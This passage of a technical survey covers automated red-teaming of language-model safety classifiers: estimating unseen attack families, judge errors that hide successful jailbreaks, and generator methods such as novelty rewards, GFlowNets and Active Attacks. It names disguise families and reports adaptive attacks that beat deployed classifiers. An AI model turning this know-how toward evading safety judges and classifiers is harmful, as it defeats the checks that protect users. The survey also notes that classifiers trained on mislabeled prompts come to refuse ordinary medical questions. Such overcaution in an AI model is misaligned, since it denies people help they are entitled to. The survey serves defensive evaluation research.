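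Even when all the ratios are finite, developers rarely know them. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must answer at least a set share of queries and get at most a set share of those answers wrong. It proves that if an evaluator knows only an upper limit on the ratios, no amount of data is enough to certify such systems in general. Certification becomes possible if the evaluator fixes a list of categories in advance and estimates how common each one is, but it is much harder than when the exact ratios are known. Across 1,024 simulated settings, a method that knew the exact ratios certified 583, while one that had to estimate them certified eight. Neither issued a false certificate. Attackers can also change $w$ after the evaluation.

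### Estimating what a generator has yet to write

Developers can at least estimate how much of a generator's own range their sample has missed. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing.

Suppose a developer draws 20 prompts from a frozen generator and sorts them into six families: nine fictional framings, five harmless-looking backstories, three format requests, one role play, one translation and one claim of authority. Three families appear only once, so removing a prompt at random has a 3 in 20 chance of removing its family from the sample. The removed prompt was a random draw like the other 19, so 15% also estimates the chance that the generator's next prompt will belong to a family the developer hasn't seen.

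In general, family $k$ appears exactly once among $n$ prompts with probability $n\,q_k(1-q_k)^{n-1}$. Let $f_1$ be the number of families that appear once, and $U_n$ the total probability of the families missing from a sample of $n$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{f_1}{n}\Big]=\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)^{n-1}=\mathbb{E}[U_{n-1}]$$

On average, the estimate is therefore exactly right for a sample with one prompt fewer and too high by at most $1/n$ for the full sample.

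Random error matters more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee from 2003 that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is within $1/n+2.42\sqrt{\ln 80/n}$ of the true value. For 20 prompts this margin is more than 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 16 points for 1,000 prompts and 5 points for 10,000. The actual error is usually smaller, since the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used an automated search to find estimators with about 20% lower mean squared error.

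A more serious limit is that the method measures the generator's range and can't identify what lies outside it, which is also true of Arora and Zhang's birthday test for GANs. In the five-family example, a sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 900 from A and 100 from B. No family would appear just once, so the estimate of unseen mass would be zero. That estimate is correct for the generator, which only produces A and B, but attackers who spread their attempts evenly across the five families would make 60% of them in the three it leaves out.

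In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) describes the same limit for fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. He compares a fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. In a week-long test of an image-processing library, a fuzzer generated 973 million inputs and found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 execution paths. The estimate includes only the paths the same fuzzer would find if it ran forever.

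The estimate also assumes that the generator's output distribution stays fixed. Böhme's fuzzer favored inputs similar to those that had led to something new. Ten minutes into a run, it had reached 70.5% of the program's statements and was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the remaining risk for fuzzers that adapt in this way. An engineer who relied on them might stop a test that needed to run orders of magnitude longer. A generator in co-training changes at every update, so a developer should freeze it and draw a new sample instead of pooling prompts from the whole run.

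The result also depends on what counts as a family. If the developer in the example treated every distinct wording as its own family, all 20 prompts would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Pal and colleagues had this problem with motion-sensor data. They divided 14 physical activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which produced 78 categories. With a finer division, about 95% of the data fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They note that merging categories can only make coverage look better.

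A developer could instead apply the formula to a sample of real attacks, to estimate how often attackers use families that the sample lacks. But such samples consist mainly of attacks that someone noticed, and attacks from a blind spot are the least likely to be noticed.

### Three explanations for a falling success rate

Suppose a generator's success rate falls from 60% to 3% during co-training. The classifier may have become stronger, the generator may have become stuck, or the judge may be failing to count successful attacks. More than one of these can happen in the same run.

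The developer can test whether the classifier has become stronger by freezing it and training a new generator against it, starting from the reference model. The old generator may have stopped exploring, whereas the new one starts with whatever variety the reference model has. If the new generator's success rate climbs to 40%, the old generator's 3% reflected its own limits. If the new one also stays near 3% with at least as much training and as many attempts per request, the classifier has probably improved, at least against generators of that kind.

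Two generators that start from the same reference model can share its limits, so the developer should repeat the test with other random seeds and other model families. Changing only the seed may not help much. In all three of Tava's runs, hypothetical framing became the most common kind of successful attack. Generators built on models from different companies are less likely to have the same tendencies, though many of those models learned from similar text.

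The old generator's output may also reveal limited coverage. In the five-family example, the generator succeeds four times as often with family B as with family A but uses A for 90% of its prompts. If it were still learning well, it would shift toward B, and the measured miss rate would rise toward 4%.

To see how the judge can cause a fall, let $a$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and $u$ the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

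$$t\,a+u\,(1-a)$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Comparison requires valid measurement* to show how two equally vulnerable chat models can appear to differ. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each model, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each model's replies.

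The same can happen over time with a single defender. Suppose 20% of attacks succeed throughout training and $u$ stays at 2%, but the generator drifts toward a style in which the judge recognizes only 50% of successes instead of 95%. The measured rate would fall from 21% to 12% even though the defender had not improved. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to a reply's style, could increase a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. When they altered replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe. They warn that a low attack success rate can therefore create a false sense of security.

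Judges can also count too many successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human review of 6,642 chat-model replies that an automated judge had counted as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to that count, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The sample contained no replies that the first judge had rated harmless, so it left out the obvious refusals, and the other judges would probably have scored better on those.

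The judges in that study were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a vote among judges can't replace human relabeling. The reviewers considered it too inefficient to label replies that the judge had counted as harmless, since most really were harmless. But a developer trying to explain a falling success rate needs to check those replies too, and a random sample is enough.

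Suppose the judge counts 30 successes in 1,000 attacks. People relabel all 30 and confirm 24. They also relabel 200 of the 970 apparent failures and find that six succeeded. At that 3% rate, the judge missed about 29 successes among the 970, so the true total is about 53 and the success rate is about 5.3% instead of 3%. With only six such cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 9%.

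The original requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published benchmark. They judged that complying with one would clearly violate the policy behind the benchmark, that seven were borderline, and that two were clearly acceptable.

### Gradient masking and cross-testing

Researchers working on image classifiers found an early form of this problem and called it gradient masking. Many attacks on images follow the gradient of the classifier's loss. A defense masks the gradient if it makes the gradient useless to the attack but leaves the classifier's errors in place. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network whose training had weakened the attack in this way without removing the errors.

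They exposed it by testing attacks computed on one network against the others. An attacker who knows everything about a network should do at least as well as one who computes the attack on a different network and hopes it transfers.

| Network under attack | Attack computed on the same network | Best attack computed on another network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% |
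| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 21.4% | 31.0% |

*Error rates under single-step attacks, from Tramèr and colleagues.*

The three ordinary networks were most vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves. The two adversarially trained networks were more vulnerable to attacks computed on other networks, so stronger attacks existed than the training method could find. After adversarial training, the average size of Inception v3's gradient had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, while the average cosine similarity between the single-step attack and a slower multi-step one had fallen from 0.13 to 0.02.

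In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner reviewed nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

A developer can build the same kind of table for text by testing generators from several training runs against the classifiers from all of those runs. A classifier that resists its own generator much better than it resists the other generators has probably adapted to its own generator's habits. An outside generator might also be stronger, in which case it would do better even against a classifier with no adversarial training, so the table should include one. Qi and colleagues' *DARWIN* table, which used saved versions from a single run, could reveal forgetting but not a gap that every version shared.

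Tramèr and colleagues also proved that a classifier which resists several fixed attacks has a limited error rate on a future attack, as long as that attack is not much stronger on average. As with the density-ratio bound, nobody can check this condition for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

### Held-out families, outside testers and harmless lookalikes

Held-out families address the missing weights directly, because the tester chooses which families to include. *DARWIN* (Qi et al.) reports only an average over such families. Separate results would be more informative, but each family would need enough prompts. A classifier that misses 3% of a family's prompts has about a 5% chance of catching every prompt in a sample of 100, so a perfect score on 100 prompts can't rule out a miss rate of almost 3%.

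A more compute-intensive design leaves out one family at a time. The developer trains a classifier without fictional framing and tests it on fictional framing, then does the same for translation and each of the other families. The average result indicates how well the training method handles a family absent from the training data. This is still a prediction about attacks that resemble those on the developer's list, and someone inventing a new strategy has no reason to stay close to that list.

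Independent testers can look for attacks outside the generator's range, especially if they are free to adapt to the finished defense. Milad Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 language-model defenses they tested, many of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. In 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated testing by the UK AI Security Institute had defeated classifiers deployed by two leading AI companies.

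A successful adversarial test proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful one shows only that a particular team didn't find one with the time and access it had. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish using these tests to prove that a failure is possible from using them as measurements. Measurements are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts. An earlier study reported that an older chat model complied with 31% of a set of unmodified requests, based on one reply to each. When Chouldechova and colleagues generated 50 replies per request, with more random sampling and a different judge, the model complied at least once with 83%.

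All these tests measure only missed attacks, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would pass them. The tester therefore also needs harmless prompts that use the same framing or vocabulary as the attacks. For example, a test that uses a held-out family of attacks framed as fiction should also include ordinary requests for help with a novel.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built a test with such pairs. They used language models to write examples that violate specific safety rules and a safe counterpart on the same topic for each. They tested 19 classifiers in eight domains, including law, finance and cybersecurity. The domains are subjects rather than attack families, but the results show that an average can hide large differences. LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% of unsafe examples about cybersecurity and only 3% of those about data-protection law.

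LlamaGuard 2 caught 87% of the unsafe examples on legal practice, the highest share of all 19 classifiers. The smaller Granite Guardian model caught 74%. If the test contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the published F1 scores imply that LlamaGuard 2 also flagged about 92% of the safe ones, compared with 11% for Granite Guardian. A test that used only unsafe examples would have ranked LlamaGuard 2 first, although it could hardly tell safe examples from unsafe ones.

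## Methods that widen the generator, and what the defender gains

Researchers have tried to make generators produce more varied prompts by rewarding novelty, sorting prompts into categories, aiming for a range of successful prompts instead of the single best one, and retraining the chat model being attacked. Most measured only how varied the prompts became. A few also trained a defender on these prompts, but it was a chat model, not a classifier.

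A generator's output can be diverse in its subjects or in its disguises. Bullwinkel et al. and Tava studied generators that were given a harmful request and had to disguise it. Many of the generators below also choose the subject, so they can become more diverse by asking about more kinds of harm without learning any new disguises.

### Rewards for novelty

Zhang-Wei Hong and colleagues introduced curiosity-driven red teaming in 2024. Their generator earns a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already written. In simplified form, the reward is

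$$R(x)=r(x)+\lambda\Big(1-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x'\in M}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)\Big)$$

where $M$ is a store of earlier prompts, $\phi$ turns a prompt into an embedding and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. As the store fills with crime novels, another crime novel earns less.

In tests by Kwon and colleagues, the novelty bonus reduced success far more than it increased variety. Each generator wrote 1,024 prompts for a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers grouped the successful prompts by meaning. The generator trained only for success had a 92% success rate, and its successful prompts formed three groups. With the novelty bonus, the success rate was 37% and the successful prompts formed four groups. Kwon and colleagues were comparing these generators with their own, and a better-tuned bonus might have reduced success less.

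The defender gained little too. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on prompts from several generators and attacked them with prompts from six sources. Chat models trained on the output of a novelty-rewarded generator stopped 82.9% of the attacks on average, compared with 81.5% for those trained on that of a generator rewarded only for success. The two generators also used different learning algorithms, so even that gain may not come from the novelty reward. The novelty-rewarded generator's published samples are all questions about weaknesses in computer networks, worded differently.

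Also in 2024, Alex Beutel and colleagues gave their generator the harmful request, then removed the part of the embedding that identifies that request before measuring distance. The bonus then depends more on the way a prompt makes the request than on the request itself.

A novelty bonus can also destabilize training. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, rewarded an 8-billion-parameter generator for differing from a fixed set of attacks it had written before training. In one configuration, the bonus made successful attacks more varied and raised the success rate on goals absent from training, but slightly lowered it on goals seen in training. Adding the bonus to the configuration that had worked best without it made training collapse, and almost no attacks succeeded. The team could not explain the collapse and lacked the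 compute to try other weights for the bonus. The bonus also doesn't directly penalize repetition, so a generator could earn it by writing the same unusual prompt every time. Padmakumar and colleagues left training a defender to future work.

### Rewards for neglected strategies

In *CoFiBreak*, from October 2026, Song and colleagues provide the signal about strategy that Bullwinkel and colleagues had thought necessary. For each harmful request, the generator writes a group of multi-turn attacks, and a language model labels the strategies in every turn from a fixed list. If $p_{i,k}$ is the share of strategy $k$ in attack $i$, and $\bar p_k$ is its average share in the group, the strategy reward is

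$$R_i=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log\bar p_k\;+\;\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

The first term is large when an attack uses strategies that are rare in the rest of the group. If the group is 80% fiction and 20% translation, an attack that uses only translation scores 1.61 and one that uses only fiction scores 0.22. The second term, with $\alpha$ set to 0.3, favors attacks that use a few strategies over attacks that mix many.

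Two further rewards discourage repetition within a strategy. They measure an attack's distance from others in its group and from attacks earlier in training, after removing information about the request, as Beutel and colleagues did. An attack earns these rewards only if a judge scores its effectiveness above a threshold.

| Version | Attack success rate, one try | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.7% | 0.259 |
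| No strategy reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| No content rewards | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Request information left in the embeddings | 70.7% | 0.220 |
| Effectiveness threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 0.321 |

*Results on 30 harmful requests, from Song and colleagues.*

Lowering the threshold to zero produced the most varied but weakest attacks. With only 30 requests, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance, but a 25-point drop is hard to explain that way.

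Song and colleagues also counted strategies using a separate list of 397 finer categories that played no part in training. For the same number of successful attacks, their generator used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, a multi-turn generator trained only for success. So the added variety wasn't limited to the categories that earned a reward. However, the generator got no strategy reward for inventing strategies outside the fixed list used in training, whereas DARWIN's strategy pool grew during training. Song and colleagues measured only the attacks and didn't train a defender on them.

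### Grids of harm and style

Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps its prompts in a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and attack styles along the other. A language model rewrites stored prompts, and a rewrite replaces an existing prompt only if it belongs in the same cell and works better. A successful role-play prompt therefore can't displace a mediocre one that uses slang. The rewriting model isn't trained on the results.

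Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained generators with such a grid, using 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles to make 154 cells. Each instruction to a generator names one cell, and the reward multiplies three probabilities: that the reply is harmful, that it contains the requested kind of harm, and that the prompt has the requested style. If the first two are 0.9 and the third is 0.1, the reward is only 0.08, so the generator gets little reward for writing a crime novel when the instruction calls for slang. The training program divides the styles among four generators and reassigns them every 400 steps according to what each generator writes most.

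| Method | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reward for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Instructions naming a cell, no reward training | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

*Share of the 154 cells filled when attacking three chat models, from Wang and colleagues.*

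A GFlowNet is trained to sample prompts with probability proportional to their reward. Fine-tuning a generator to follow instructions that named a cell filled at least as many cells as the GFlowNet did, without reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues had similarly covered several languages by naming the language in each instruction. Padmakumar and colleagues also built variety into the instructions, which specified an example of the goal and a way to disguise it, and found that the generator tended to use both. Specifying variety in the instructions seems easier than relying on a reward to produce it.

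The number of generators mattered less than in outlier detection. Against Gemma, two generators filled 96% of the cells, and four or eight filled 98%.

A cell counts as filled even if its prompt doesn't work. Wang and colleagues also published the total harmfulness score over all cells, which averages 0.62 to 0.86 per filled cell, depending on the chat model. The GFlowNet's range is 0.67 to 0.82, so the extra cells don't appear to contain mainly weak attacks. The method kept its lead when a different language model relabeled the styles. Wang and colleagues did not train a defender, and their coverage figure applies only to the 11 styles they chose.

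### Sampling in proportion to reward

Seanie Lee and colleagues brought GFlowNets to red teaming in 2024. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the prompts with the highest reward, whereas a GFlowNet tries to match a whole distribution. If $\pi(x)$ is the generator's probability of writing prompt $x$ and $R(x)$ is the prompt's reward, training minimizes

$$\big(\log Z+\log\pi(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

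where $Z$ is a learned constant. The loss is zero for every prompt only when $\pi(x)=R(x)/Z$. Lee and colleagues also multiplied the reward by the prompt's probability under the reference model, to keep the generator fluent. With that choice, as Yun and colleagues' derivation shows, the target is the same $q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\exp(r(x)/\beta)$ that is optimal for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The GFlowNet can reach that distribution by a better route, partly because it can train on stored successes. But even a perfect one would inherit the reference model's preference for some families.

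Kwon and colleagues' Stable-GFlowNet, from May 2026, removes the reference model from the target. To exclude gibberish, it instead gives a reward of zero to any prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable. It also eliminates $Z$, which is hard to estimate, by comparing prompts in pairs:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

If $x_1$ has three times the reward of $x_2$, the generator should write it three times as often. If it writes it 30 times as often, the loss is $(\log 10)^2$, or about 5.3. Training skips pairs whose rewards hardly differ, since the difference may be noise from the judge. It therefore corrects an imbalance between two equally successful prompts only indirectly, by comparing each with prompts that have different rewards.

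Kwon and colleagues added these changes one at a time and counted groups of successful attacks. The ordinary GFlowNet found 14 groups. Replacing the reference model with the fluency filter raised the count to 67, comparing pairs raised it to 108, and skipping similar pairs to 121. The first change increased the count the most, as one would expect if the reference model's preferences were limiting variety.

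The method still balances individual prompts rather than attack families, so if every prompt succeeded, a family with a thousand times as many possible wordings as another would appear a thousand times as often.

To see what a defender gains, Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter chat model to refuse each generator's prompts, then attacked every copy with every generator. Jailbreak-R1, an 8-billion-parameter generator from other researchers, served as an outside test.

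| Chat model fine-tuned on prompts from | GFlowNet attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks | Jailbreak-R1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 93.8% | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1% | 83.2% | 4.8% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 19.9% | 56.3% | 0.3% |
| GFlowNet | 4.7% | 22.5% | 3.0% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

*Attack success rates, from Kwon and colleagues.*

The chat model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts resisted GFlowNet attacks better than the one trained on the GFlowNet's own prompts. The variety of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts is a more likely explanation than their strength, because both generators had succeeded about equally often against the original chat model, but in the main comparison Stable-GFlowNet's successes formed 134 groups and the GFlowNet's about 18. The chat model trained on Rainbow Teaming's prompts did poorly, so training on attacks organized in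 a grid doesn't guarantee protection against attacks from other generators.

Every generator in the table except Jailbreak-R1 chose its own subjects, so the gains may come from covering more kinds of harm rather than more ways to disguise a request. The comparison also includes no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the chat models began refusing ordinary requests.

### Retraining the chat model under attack

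In *Active Attacks*, Yun and colleagues fine-tune the chat model at regular intervals to refuse the successful prompts collected so far, so that those prompts stop earning a reward. They then reset the generator to the reference model and let it search again. By default they run five rounds. They train a final generator on the successful prompts from all rounds and use 1,024 of its prompts to fine-tune the defender.

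Tava found that co-training delays the generator's narrowing but does not prevent it. Resetting the generator should help, because each round then starts with the reference model's variety instead of the patterns learned in the previous round. Pooling examples from the rounds should also keep the defender from forgetting earlier ones. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

| Chat models fine-tuned on prompts from | Success-only attacks | Novelty-rewarded attacks | GFlowNet attacks | *Active Attacks* |
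|---|---|---|---|---|
| No generator | 92% | 82% | 97% | 89% |
| Success-only generator | under 1% | 17% | 37% | 55% |
| Novelty-rewarded generator | 13% | 0% | 39% | 49% |
| GFlowNet | 7% | 16% | 2% | 28% |
| *Active Attacks* | 0% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

*Attack success rates averaged over four chat models and three runs, calculated from Yun and colleagues.*

Each narrower generator produced a defender that stopped nearly all of that generator's own attacks but far fewer attacks from other generators. Training on the output of *Active Attacks* closed these gaps. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned nine other chat models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that *Active Attacks* had collected by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model. Those nine models stopped between 97% and 99% of the test attacks, compared with 56% to nearly 100% when fine-tuned on GFlowNet prompts.

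The paper's headline figure, a relative gain of more than 400 times, is less informative. It divides the 31.28% success rate of *Active Attacks* against a chat model trained on GFlowNet prompts by the GFlowNet's 0.07% success rate against a chat model trained on *Active Attacks* prompts. Both the attack and the chat model differ between the two rates, so the ratio doesn't measure an improvement in either.

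Yun and colleagues measured variety by kind of harm, using the 11 hazard categories of LlamaGuard 2. The published prompts from *Active Attacks* fall into six of them, while those from each earlier generator fall into one. Most of the prompts are short, undisguised questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining the target broadens the subjects a generator covers, but it provides little evidence about fictional framing, translation or other attack families.

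Some of the added variety comes from harmless prompts. The only published example from the "specialized advice" category in the main set of samples asks how doctors treat tetanus, and another set includes a question about preventing other people from using one's network. These prompts earned a reward because the judge had counted the replies as harmful, and a defender trained on such prompts learns to refuse ordinary questions. Yun and colleagues found no loss of ability on six general benchmarks, including science questions and arithmetic, but those tests probably wouldn't reveal that a chat model had started refusing medical questions.

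### Training data that doesn't depend on the reward

Developers can also collect training data without using a reward, rather than correcting one that narrows the generator. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for classifiers that check both prompts and replies. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, for example, permitted content includes explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual safety training writes prompts and replies for every category. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, add known jailbreak techniques, and combine these changes. Another model writes new attacks from descriptions of jailbreak techniques.

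None of these steps rewards a model for fooling the classifier, so a successful framing doesn't displace the others. Coverage depends on the constitution and the list of known techniques. The permitted categories also supply harmless examples that are close to forbidden content.

A chat model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running costs rose by 23.7%. These figures compare having classifiers with having none, so they can't show how much the variety of the training data contributed.

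Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier version, with rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail that an unprotected model would give. That version refused far more harmless requests than the later one, so this test doesn't show that the later version, with its low rate of false alarms, would resist human attackers as well.

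*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected chat model's internal activations instead of the text. Errors overlapped less between the probe and an external classifier than between two external classifiers, so combining the two kinds should leave fewer shared blind spots. But the probe was trained on scores that another constitutional classifier had assigned to the same kind of synthetic data, so an attack family missing from that data could still get past both.

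Latent adversarial training avoids the need to write attacks at all. If $h_\theta(x)$ is the network's internal representation of a prompt, training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\big[-\log p_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\big]$$

In latent adversarial training, the inner step searches for the small change $\delta$ to the network's activations that does the most damage, and the outer step trains the network to give the right answer anyway. Gradients can guide this search directly, as they do for images. Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed the method in 2024 as a defense against failures that developers hadn't foreseen, and reported that it usually improved robustness to new kinds of attack. But the search covers only changes of up to size $\epsilon$ to the activations of the training prompts, and a new disguise may move the activations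 much farther.

### Updating the classifier after release

Developers can also accept that some attack families will be missing and try to train the classifier on them soon after they appear. In an approach called rapid response, a language model writes many variations of a few newly observed jailbreaks, and developers train the classifier on those variations, but they can only do this once someone has noticed the attack.

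*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated that step. Its classifier, a small model with 137 million parameters, measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of the training examples. A prompt beyond a set distance counts as unfamiliar and triggers an update to a small part of the weights. In a test with ten types of jailbreak, the system flagged about 95% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar. The classifier then needed a median of two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance on a given type.

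Unfamiliar prompts can be harmless, but all the updates in the experiment used genuine jailbreaks. The published precision and recall imply that the detector also marked about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If the system treated those as attacks, it would learn to block them. Yang and colleagues trained the detector on ordinary prompts of under 100 characters, so a long harmless prompt might also look unfamiliar.

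They also updated one classifier on all ten types in sequence, and it ended up catching every test jailbreak. But they tested each type right after training on it, so the results don't show whether the classifier later forgot it.

Yang and colleagues measured F1 on the 954 familiar prompts, 640 of which were unsafe, to check whether the updates harmed ordinary performance. F1 stayed at about 85% throughout. When they updated all the weights instead of a small part, the classifier caught every jailbreak, but its F1 was 80%. A classifier that flagged all 954 prompts would score about the same, if "unsafe" is the positive class, as is usual.
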